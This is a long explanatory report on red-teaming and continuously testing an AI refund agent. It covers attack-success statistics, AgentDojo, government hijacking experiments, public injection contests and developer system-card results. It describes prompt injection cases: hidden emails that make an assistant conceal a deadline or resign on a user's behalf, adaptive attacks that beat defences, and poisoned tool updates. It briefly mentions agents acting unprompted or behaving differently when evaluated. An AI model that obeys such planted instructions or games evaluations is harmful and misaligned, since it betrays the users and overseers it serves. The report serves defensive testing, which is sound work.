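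The US definition of a "control incident" also leaves out much of what the retailer's red team looks for. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed, and the agencies count a malicious email as an instruction. It would not be a control incident if the refund agent leaked an address because a stranger told it to, but it could be one if, without being told to, the agent started giving refunds to win good reviews.

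Some of the advice is excessive for the retailer. It doesn't have the model's internal parameters, so it need not worry about an agent copying them, and a small exercise on dummy data hardly justifies an outside auditor. The isolated copy, expiring keys, restricted network and rehearsed shutdown are still worth having, and they take little extra work once the template includes them.

The retailer should apply them most strictly to the attack program. The refund agent can only read, look up, pay and reply, and in the test it uses only dummy systems. An attack agent with a capable model, a tool for running code and an open internet connection could do far more damage than the system it is testing. It needs only one test mailbox and the ability to place test orders, so the network should block everything else.

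## What red-team results do and do not show

In the red-team exercise on the refund agent, 31 of 1,200 attack attempts reached a defined harmful outcome, an attack success rate of 2.6%. The retailer can use this rate to help check whether a repair worked, but it is a much weaker measure of how safe the agent is, because the testers chose which attacks to try.

Suppose people wrote 19 of the successful emails by hand and the program generated the other 12. The success rate would be 9.5% for the 200 handwritten emails and 1.2% for the 1,000 automated ones. If the program had sent another 1,000 emails that all failed, the overall rate would have dropped to 1.4% without anyone improving the agent.

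### What to report with the rate

An attack success rate means little unless the testers also state these facts:

| Fact | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Attempts allowed | Up to 20 emails for each goal, with the rate counted per email |
| Attacker's knowledge | The refund policy, but not the agent's instructions |
| Harmful outcome | A payment that breaks the policy, or another customer's details in a sent email |
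| Judge | The payments log and a text search, with a person deciding unclear cases |
| Usefulness with the defence on | The share of honest refund requests that the agent still handles correctly |

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. But the new method was allowed 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the older method was judged on a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of working, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will work.

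Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that much of what looked like the effect of a sophisticated method came from repeated attempts.

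Red-team results also depend on how harm is defined. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, though there is nothing wrong with answering it. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it counted blocked lookups as successes.

A judge's mistakes can also distort the rate, especially when real successes are rare. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

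(share of real successes the judge recognises × α) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − α))

Suppose 1% of attacks on the refund agent succeed, and a language model acting as judge detects 90% of those successes but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. Comparing two agents doesn't cancel out the error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mix of missed successes and false successes differs between the systems. Using the payments log to judge refunds avoids most of this problem.

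The last fact in the table is the easiest to leave out. An agent can reach an attack success rate of zero by ignoring every email. Suppose a new filter cuts the refund agent's rate from 2.6% to 0.5% but sends one in ten honest emails to staff. At three minutes each, those 200 emails a day would take staff ten hours, and the retailer might do better with a stricter rule in the payments system.

### How repeated attempts add up

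An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

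If 1% of malicious emails succeed, an attacker who sends 100 will succeed once on average. The refund agent receives 2,000 emails a day, so 100 more would add only 5% to its workload, and the attacker could spread them over a week.

Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success, so applying the formula to an average success rate can mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single very strong attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Applied to the 4.7% rate, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

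Suppose, for example, that there are two ways to attack the refund agent, one with a 2% chance of success per email and one that never works, so the average is 1%. An attacker who picks one at random and uses it for 100 emails has a 43% chance of success, which is less than the 63% in the table. But an attacker who knows from the start which one can work has an 87% chance. Testers who report only the average therefore can't say what a well-informed attacker would achieve.

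### What a run of failures can support

After the repairs, suppose the red team makes 300 new attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, the team looks for the p at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

If no trial in a red-team test produces a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

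That is a weak claim for an agent that anyone can email. At 1% per attempt, a stranger who sent 100 emails would be more likely than not to succeed. The retailer would need about 5,800 failures in a row to claim that the stranger has at most a 5% chance of succeeding with 100 emails.

A statistical bound on the attack success rate assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of what attackers will send, and nobody can draw such a sample. Three hundred rewordings of five attack ideas are closer to five trials than to 300, and they don't test a sixth idea at all. The bound is useful for checking that a particular attack no longer works, but extending it to attacks in general has no statistical basis.

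Fixed rules such as the £100 limit don't need this kind of statistics, because an engineer can test them directly.

### AgentDojo

Much of the research on agents uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings: an office with email and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each security case pairs an honest task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, while hidden text contains an instruction to send money to someone else.

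Ordinary software then checks what happened to the simulated accounts. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. They measured how many legitimate tasks the agent solved without an attack, how many it solved correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieved their goal.

The models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker models also failed at the attacker's task. Averages also obscured large differences between tasks. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, while one attack in the travel setting never succeeded, because it required the agent to carry out two unrelated malicious actions.

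Knowing more about the target helped the attacker only slightly. The success rate rose from 45.8% to 47.7% when the injected message addressed the correct user and model by name, and fell to about 23% when it used a wrong name. Hiding the name of the retailer's model might therefore stop an attacker who carelessly guesses it, but it wouldn't stop one who leaves the name out.

One defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the legitimate task needed the same tools as the attack. The refund agent is such a case because it needs the payments tool to do its job. A separate injection detector raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful, a loss that the attack success rate does not measure.

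Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers and to test whether their relative security changes with the route of attack. But an American experiment showed that a new model's score on the original attacks is a poor guide to its security.

### The January 2025 hijacking experiment

The US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed CAISI, tested an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo's results had placed this model among the best at resisting hijacking. The institute's staff and red teamers from the UK's AISI developed new attacks specifically for this model. They designed the attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office setting and kept others for the test.

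CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that, on held-out tasks, the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the particular system. Someone who had seen only the 11% result would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

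These figures are easy to confuse with 57% and 80%, the same experiment's average success rates across five malicious tasks after one attempt and after 25. If each task had a 57% chance of success on every independent attempt, all five would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80% because some tasks remained hard.

The five tasks also differed in how harmful they were. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal a user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at the rate for each task as well as the average. The retailer should likewise report wrong refunds and leaked addresses separately, since in a combined rate a fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

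In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence they face. The attacks got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a company could hire. Gray Swan ran both of the large competitions described here, with support from AISI and the main AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a smaller contest held in late 2025.

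| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes divided by attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | Usually a harmful action that the agent's reply also concealed |

The similar percentages do not show that agents had barely improved, because the later contest had different models and scenarios, covered only indirect injection, and usually required the attacker to hide what had happened. The organisers of the first contest also preferred a different denominator, user sessions, which gave an average success rate of 12.7% overall, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones.

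Every model in the 2025 contest failed at least once on every target behaviour. The researchers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models.

The later contest produced lower attack success rates for the best models. Dziemian and colleagues report rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

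Participants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that the retailer's attackers would lack. But they had only one turn, so they could not keep working on an agent over several emails. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of security in real use.

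Opus 4.5's 0.5% also does not show how many different scenarios it failed in. In about 12,000 attempts, participants broke it at least once in 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios. Successes against all the models kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

The results depended heavily on who took part. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, the largest in 21 scenarios. Four of the five families each came from a single participant. Without those four people, the models would have looked safer than they were. If a retailer hires two testers for two weeks, its results will also depend on which testers it happens to hire.

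Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government centre CAISI, concludes that comparing models in this way can help organisations choose one, because robustness differed sharply between models and did not simply follow capability.

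Many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, which is another reason to run each retest many times.

### Where the figures stood in late 2026

Gray Swan has turned the later contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents in the software that companies use to run them. The bounty is closer to a deployer's situation than a contest between models is, because the surrounding software can block an attack or make it worse.

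Developers also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table gives figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) and TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code, 200 attempts | 0% |
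| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Using a web browser, adaptive attacker, before added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |
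| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of direct injection | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 3.77% |

Results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, depended heavily on the agent's job. The model resisted every attack while writing code, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a screen. The retailer can use the system card to rule out a weak model, but it can't estimate its own risk from any of these rows because its refund agent does neither job.

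The progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is impressive, but the fall from 31.5% to zero may overstate it. The higher figure is for an agent without its extra safeguards, whereas The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial, zero successes support an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate, and only for similar scenarios. The same model does fail elsewhere, with Gray Swan's figure at 2.0% after 15 attempts.

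Results are harder to compare across companies because their tests differ. OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which looks like a 3.7% failure rate, compared with 31.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI tested known attacks on one type of task, while Anthropic's attacker adapted to what the model did. Google and Meta put no such number in their cards. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's later percentages measure success in its own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

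The newest results continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on three recent Claude models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Attacks that only disguised a request almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds.

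Some researchers measure what an attack costs instead of how often it works. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across such requests for less than an estimated $14,000.

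These tests concern dangerous advice rather than refunds, but cost would be a useful measure for the retailer too. A thief has little reason to spend £14,000 on an attack that yields at most £10,000 before someone stops it, though the attack could be profitable if it also works on 50 other shops.

By late 2026, the best models resisted most familiar injections, and attackers needed more skill or more attempts than in early 2025. No published result shows that an agent can withstand a skilled attacker with plenty of time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

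### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found significant questions about what red teaming means, what role it can play in regulation and how it relates to the older cybersecurity practice of the same name. They think red teaming can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

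Part of the problem is that "red teaming" has no fixed scope. A company can say it has red-teamed its agent after spending an afternoon sending it rude messages, and customers have no way to tell this from two weeks of serious attacks on the payments system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red teaming began in military war games as a way to question whether a proposed solution would work at all. Applied to the retailer, this might mean asking why a program should pay refunds to strangers without human review, as well as whether an email can trick it.

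Companies and researchers also leave out their methods. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed published studies and found that the definition of attack success rate was often ambiguous and the calculation was missing from the accompanying code. The published accounts of GovTech's and Knovel's tests don't give the number of flaws found.

The most damaging criticism is that nobody has to act on the results. The retailer could commission an excellent exercise, file the report and launch the agent unchanged, leaving its customers no safer. The report might even hurt the retailer in court, since it would be hard to argue that a leak was unforeseeable if the report had described it.

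Bullwinkel and colleagues, who run red-team exercises themselves, acknowledge many open questions about how to conduct them and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

The criticism is much stronger against using red teaming to certify an agent than against using it to find flaws. A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, no matter how the testers chose their attacks or what percentage of them succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their objections. For example, the retailer's testers found that the agent would tell customers a neighbour's name and address, which was worth fixing however often it happened.

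Failed attacks can't prove that an agent is secure. OpenAI made a similar point about tests of whether its own model behaves as intended, writing in a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The six cyber agencies also admit that methods for evaluating agents are still immature. Hiring a more prestigious tester won't solve the retailer's problem, because there is no accepted pass mark to apply.

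Feffer and Sinha offer a bank of questions for planning and reporting a red-team exercise. To make it harder to run the exercise just for show, the retailer could answer these questions in writing before the testers start, and agree which findings would delay the launch. Agreeing this early matters because a manager who is days from a launch will be tempted to decide that a flaw is minor.

An honest summary of the retailer's results might read: "Testers who knew our refund policy but not the agent's instructions made 1,200 attempts and found three flaws, which we have repaired. Another 300 attempts failed. A more skilled or patient attacker may still succeed and could take up to £10,000 a day." The £10,000 is the daily cap, so it doesn't depend on the testers' skill. The retailer has no equivalent figure for leaked addresses.

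## When to test again: regular red teaming over an agent's life

A red-team report describes an agent as it was during the test. Over the following year, the retailer will probably reword the refund agent's instructions, move to a newer model and connect more tools, while attackers develop new techniques. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "regular security assessments", including red-team exercises aimed at how agents behave. IMDA advises organisations to keep testing after deployment and to audit agents "at regular intervals". Neither specifies an interval, whereas PCI DSS and DORA require yearly tests. However, the refund agent may fall outside the scope of both.

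### Fixed dates, changes and continuous testing

"Regular" can mean on fixed dates, after every change, or all the time.

| Schedule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates, such as a two-week exercise every year | Problems that have built up unnoticed, such as forgotten permissions | Anything that goes wrong between exercises, until the next one |
| After a change, such as a new model | Flaws that the change introduced, before customers meet them | New attacks on an unchanged agent, and changes that nobody reported |
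| Continuous, with a program that attacks a test copy every night or week | Familiar kinds of attack that start to work | Harms that the program can't recognise, and differences between the copy and the live agent |

A weak test that runs often can beat a strong one that runs rarely. Suppose a flaw appears at a random moment, tests take place at intervals of T, and each test has an independent chance d of finding the flaw. The flaw then survives on average for:

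T × (1/d − 1/2)

On average, a new flaw stays open for half the interval between tests, plus a full interval for each test that misses it. A yearly test with an 80% chance of finding the flaw therefore leaves it open for nine months, compared with nine and a half weeks for a weekly test with a 10% chance.

But the program keeps its 10% chance only if it tries something new each week. If it sends the same emails every time, a flaw it missed in the first week will probably go undetected all year. If the program can't detect the harm, d is zero and running it more often won't help.

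### How quickly a test result goes out of date

An agent can become less secure without changing, because attacks improve. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained a model by trial and error to write prompt injections, then tried them on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the AgentDojo benchmark. They succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 8% for the best earlier attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an old model by then, but companies keep old models running.

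Known attacks also come back in new forms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from live websites and tried them on browser agents. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when copied word for word. When a program analysed each failure, rewrote the injection and tried again, the average success rate reached 79%. Part of that increase comes from having more attempts, but a company that only replayed old attacks would still have badly overestimated its security. *AgentCanary* (2026) also refined attacks in this way and found failures that fixed tests missed, although some of the refined attacks made models more cautious.

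Model updates can make an agent more or less secure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) ran the same attacks on older and newer coding agents and found the newer ones harder to attack, partly because some of them no longer show the model every tool's full description. But *ToolHazard* (2026) found newer models only marginally safer against instructions planted in an agent's surroundings.

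*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the term "model safety regression" for an update that weakens a safety property the agent relies on. For example, extra training for one task can change what a model refuses to do in other tasks.

Changing a single setting can affect an agent's security as much as changing the model. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested models that control robot arms. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. The paper's explanation is that a more capable agent is more likely to complete a harmful task. The success rate of indirect injection, the retailer's main worry, varied much less across the models and settings (82% to 91%). The effort result therefore doesn't predict how the refund agent would handle a malicious email, but it is a reason not to assume that last month's test still applies after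 an engineer raises the effort setting.

An agent's tools can change without the deployer deciding to change them. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and found that a tool can keep its permissions after its code changes. In experiments where an update added malicious code to a harmless tool, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the tool usually kept working normally. The malicious code ran inside the tool, so the model had nothing suspicious to read.

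### Tests from design to retirement

Each stage of an agent's life needs a different test, because the retailer has a different decision to make.

| Stage | Test | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Go through the threat model with the engineers | Attack routes that have no control yet | Whether to build the agent, and with which tools |
| Before release | Regression tests, then a red-team exercise on a copy | Flaws found, and the kinds of attack that failed | Whether to release it |
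| Limited rollout | Staff check its decisions on a small share of real emails | Error rate on real requests | Whether to expand, wait or withdraw |
| Production | Tests after changes, a weekly attack program and planted bad claims | New failures, and how fast staff respond | Whether to keep, restrict or roll back the agent |
| Retirement | Try the old keys and search for leftover notes | Refused logins and empty searches | Whether to close its entry in the register |

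IMDA suggests that organisations test before release whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order, and handles errors. It also recommends testing groups of agents together, for instance to see what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one.

IMDA suggests starting the rollout with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems, as GovTech did with its coding assistants. The retailer can't choose its customers, but it can give the agent 100 of the 2,000 emails it receives each day and have staff check every decision. If the agent makes no wrong refunds in two weeks, or 1,400 emails, its error rate on similar emails is probably below about 0.2%. At full volume, that could still mean four wrong refunds a day. This result would also be very weak evidence of how the agent handles attacks, because there may have been no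 malicious emails among the 1,400.

Tests on a copy can't replace monitoring of the live agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. They recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more or less freedom. IMDA adds that organisations should use what they learn from monitoring to improve their tests. If a supervisor notices a strange email that nearly tricked the agent, the organisation should add it to the test suite by the end of the week.

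Retirement is easy to neglect because the agent has stopped causing trouble. However, its payments key may still work, and its notes on customers may still exist in backups or in another agent's memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with the agents that are running. Deleting the register entry won't disable the key if the payments system doesn't check the register, so an engineer should cancel the key, then try to use it and confirm that the system rejects it. To test whether the notes have been deleted, the retailer could add one about an invented customer before the deletion and search every copy for it afterwards. It should keep the payment records and logs that it may need for disputes.

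### Which changes should trigger a test

IMDA lists four kinds of trigger for reviewing an agent again. The examples from the retailer are invented.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model updates, tool modifications | The supplier releases a new model version |
| Environmental | Domain shifts, changes in business context | The shop starts selling £900 phones as well as mugs |
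| Performance | Anomalous behaviour, degraded performance | Refunds double in a week |
| Regulatory | Changes in compliance requirements | A new rule gives customers longer to return goods |

A product team is most likely to miss the environmental trigger, because no engineer has changed the agent. For example, a retailer that sold only mugs may attract new thieves when it starts selling phones. The retailer should also add its own trigger for newly published attacks, since an attack like the one in *Learning to Inject* could make an old test result worthless even if the retailer has changed nothing.

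Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. The retailer can keep the model version fixed in its settings and record a digital fingerprint of each tool's code, so that the gateway blocks any tool whose fingerprint no longer matches. Kan and colleagues point out that this check can't tell whether a modification is malicious, but a mismatch is still a good reason to start a test.

The next decision is how much testing the change needs. The template's change rule is guided by IMDA's risk-based sorting of changes into minor, material and critical. The number of lines an engineer edits is a poor guide to the category. Three changes to the refund agent, each of which might take an afternoon, need very different amounts of testing.

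**A reworded prompt.** The product team replaces "reply politely" with "do everything you can to put things right". This is a minor change in IMDA's terms, and it doesn't affect the payment check, which doesn't use the prompt. But the model still writes most of each reply, and it might start promising free replacements that nobody has authorised. If 3% of replies contain such a promise, a test of ten emails has a 74% chance of missing the problem, and a test of 100 has a 5% chance. The team doesn't need a human red team for this change, but it should run at least 100 test emails, which a program can do quickly, and release the new wording if it finds no problems.

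**A new model version** is a material change. The retailer's old tests will tend to make the new version look safer than it is, because many of them are attacks developed against the old one. The new version might still fail against new attacks, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the US government's hijacking experiment. The retailer should run its regression tests on both versions, let its attack program adapt to the new one for a few days, and then give human testers two or three days with it. It also needs to check that honest customers still get their refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a way to roll back to a version known to behave well, so the retailer should keep the old set-up ready.

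The retailer should treat **a tool that changes delivery addresses** as critical, even if it has only 20 lines of code. An attacker who controls a customer's email account could now redirect that customer's parcel. A dishonest customer could send a parcel to a friend, say that it never arrived, and claim a refund. The £10,000 daily cap does not cover stolen goods. If 300 orders worth £60 each are waiting for dispatch, £18,000 of stock is exposed on top of the refunds.

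The regression tests don't cover any of this, because the team wrote them before the tool existed. The retailer needs to revisit the threat model and add controls, such as asking customers to log in and confirm a new address, and sending refund claims on redirected parcels to a supervisor. Human testers should then attack the address and refund tools together, since the most profitable fraud uses both.

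### How OpenAI tests continuously

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes continuous testing of an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. The process has five steps:

1. The attacker writes an injection, such as an email for the agent to find.
2. A simulator predicts how the agent would respond, and returns its reasoning and actions.
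3. The attacker uses that response to improve the injection, several times if necessary, before choosing a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model to resist the attacks that work.
5. Engineers use the records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

In one example, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-team campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI also describes regression testing for its newer models, in which it checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

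These are a developer's own accounts of its product. The one about the browser agent is good evidence that continuous testing finds flaws, but weak evidence of how much safer the agent became, because it gives no attack success rates from before and after the repairs.

The retailer can copy only part of this. It can't retrain its supplier's model or see all of the model's reasoning, but it can see every tool call in its test copy, which an outside attacker can't. Its attack program could use those records to improve the attack emails each week. When an attack works, the retailer would usually have to change a tool, a limit or a fixed rule, and those changes would stay in place after the next model update.

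### Falling attack costs

Frequent testing matters more as attacks get cheaper. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful attack cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, a 61% fall in cost.

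The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a network is also a different task from tricking a refund agent by email. The retailer shouldn't take $168 as the cost of breaking into its systems, but it should expect the cost of a serious attempt to keep falling.

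Cheaper attacks attract thieves who would not have tried before. An attack with a 1% chance of stealing £10,000 is worth up to £100 to a thief. It makes no sense at a cost of £250, but a 61% price cut brings the cost down to about £98. The retailer can now expect the attack, even though the agent is no weaker than before.

Cheaper models also save the defender money, but they don't reduce the cost of checking alarms. Suppose the weekly attack program uses £20 of computing and raises five alarms, each of which takes a £40-an-hour engineer 15 minutes to check. That comes to £70 a week, or £3,640 a year. The engineer's time accounts for £50 of the weekly cost, so even free computing would cut the total by less than a third.

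The retailer could reasonably run regression tests on every change and the attack program every week, with a few days of human testing for a new model or an important tool. It could run a full exercise once a year, at a cost of perhaps £20,000 including repairs. The yearly interval is only a convention, and the retailer should shorten it if exercises keep finding serious flaws.

### Will automated tests crowd out human testers?

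Some security specialists will worry that a plan like this gradually squeezes out open-ended testing by people, its most valuable part. A chart of 3,000 passed tests looks better to a board than one odd result that two people found in a fortnight, so a manager who is short of money will be tempted to cut the open-ended work. The remaining testers may spend their time checking alarms, and engineers may learn to satisfy the test suite instead of thinking about attackers.

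The worry is justified, but models can now invent attacks too. OpenAI's attacker found strategies that the company's human testers had not found, and Constantin reports that the models in the network test formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

People are still needed to notice harms that nobody has defined, such as the leak of a neighbour's address in the retailer's exercise. A program that searched replies for the invented customers' addresses would have missed it, however many attempts it checked, because the neighbour wasn't a customer. Somebody had to read the reply and realise that the neighbour might object.

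The retailer can protect this kind of work by giving it a separate budget that nobody may spend on checking alarms. It should also tell the testers which attacks the program already covers, so they can look elsewhere. It should judge them by the new kinds of failure they find, not the number of emails they send. If a yearly exercise finds only things the program could have found, the retailer should try different testers or a different brief before deciding that nothing is left to find.

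## Who does what: security specialists and product engineers

A testing schedule works only if somebody runs each test and somebody acts on the result. At the retailer, the engineers who built the refund agent know it best, the security specialists know the most about attacks, and the head of customer support has to explain bad refunds to the finance director. IMDA divides this kind of work among four groups.

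| Group | IMDA's examples of its duties | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the approach to risk | The finance director and the head of customer support |
| Product teams | Design and build the agent, test it before release, monitor it afterwards and educate users | A product manager and four engineers |
| Cybersecurity teams | Define baselines and templates, and carry out regular red teaming and threat modelling | A head of security and two specialists |
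| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report problems | The support supervisors |

These duties overlap in testing. Product teams test the agent before release and security teams red-team it, so a red-team exercise just before launch falls under both. If each team assumes the other has covered malicious emails, nobody will test how the agent handles them. The retailer could have the product team check whether the agent serves honest customers properly, and the security team check whether dishonest customers can misuse it.

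Monitoring is harder to divide because an alert rarely identifies its cause. If refunds double overnight, the reason could be an injection, a wrong price in the database or a batch of faulty mugs. Neither team knows whose problem it is until somebody investigates, so the retailer needs one person on duty who always investigates first.

IMDA's lists also leave out three jobs: fixing the flaws the red team finds, switching the agent off, and accepting residual risk (the risk that remains once controls are in place). IMDA advises organisations to decide whether they can tolerate that risk, but it doesn't assign the decision to any of the four groups.

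### Dividing the work between organisations

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the work between organisations instead of teams. They address their advice on design mainly to developers, their advice on development to developers and vendors, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. They cover red teaming under both development and operation. They give threat modelling its own heading under deployment because an agent can change the threats to the systems around it.

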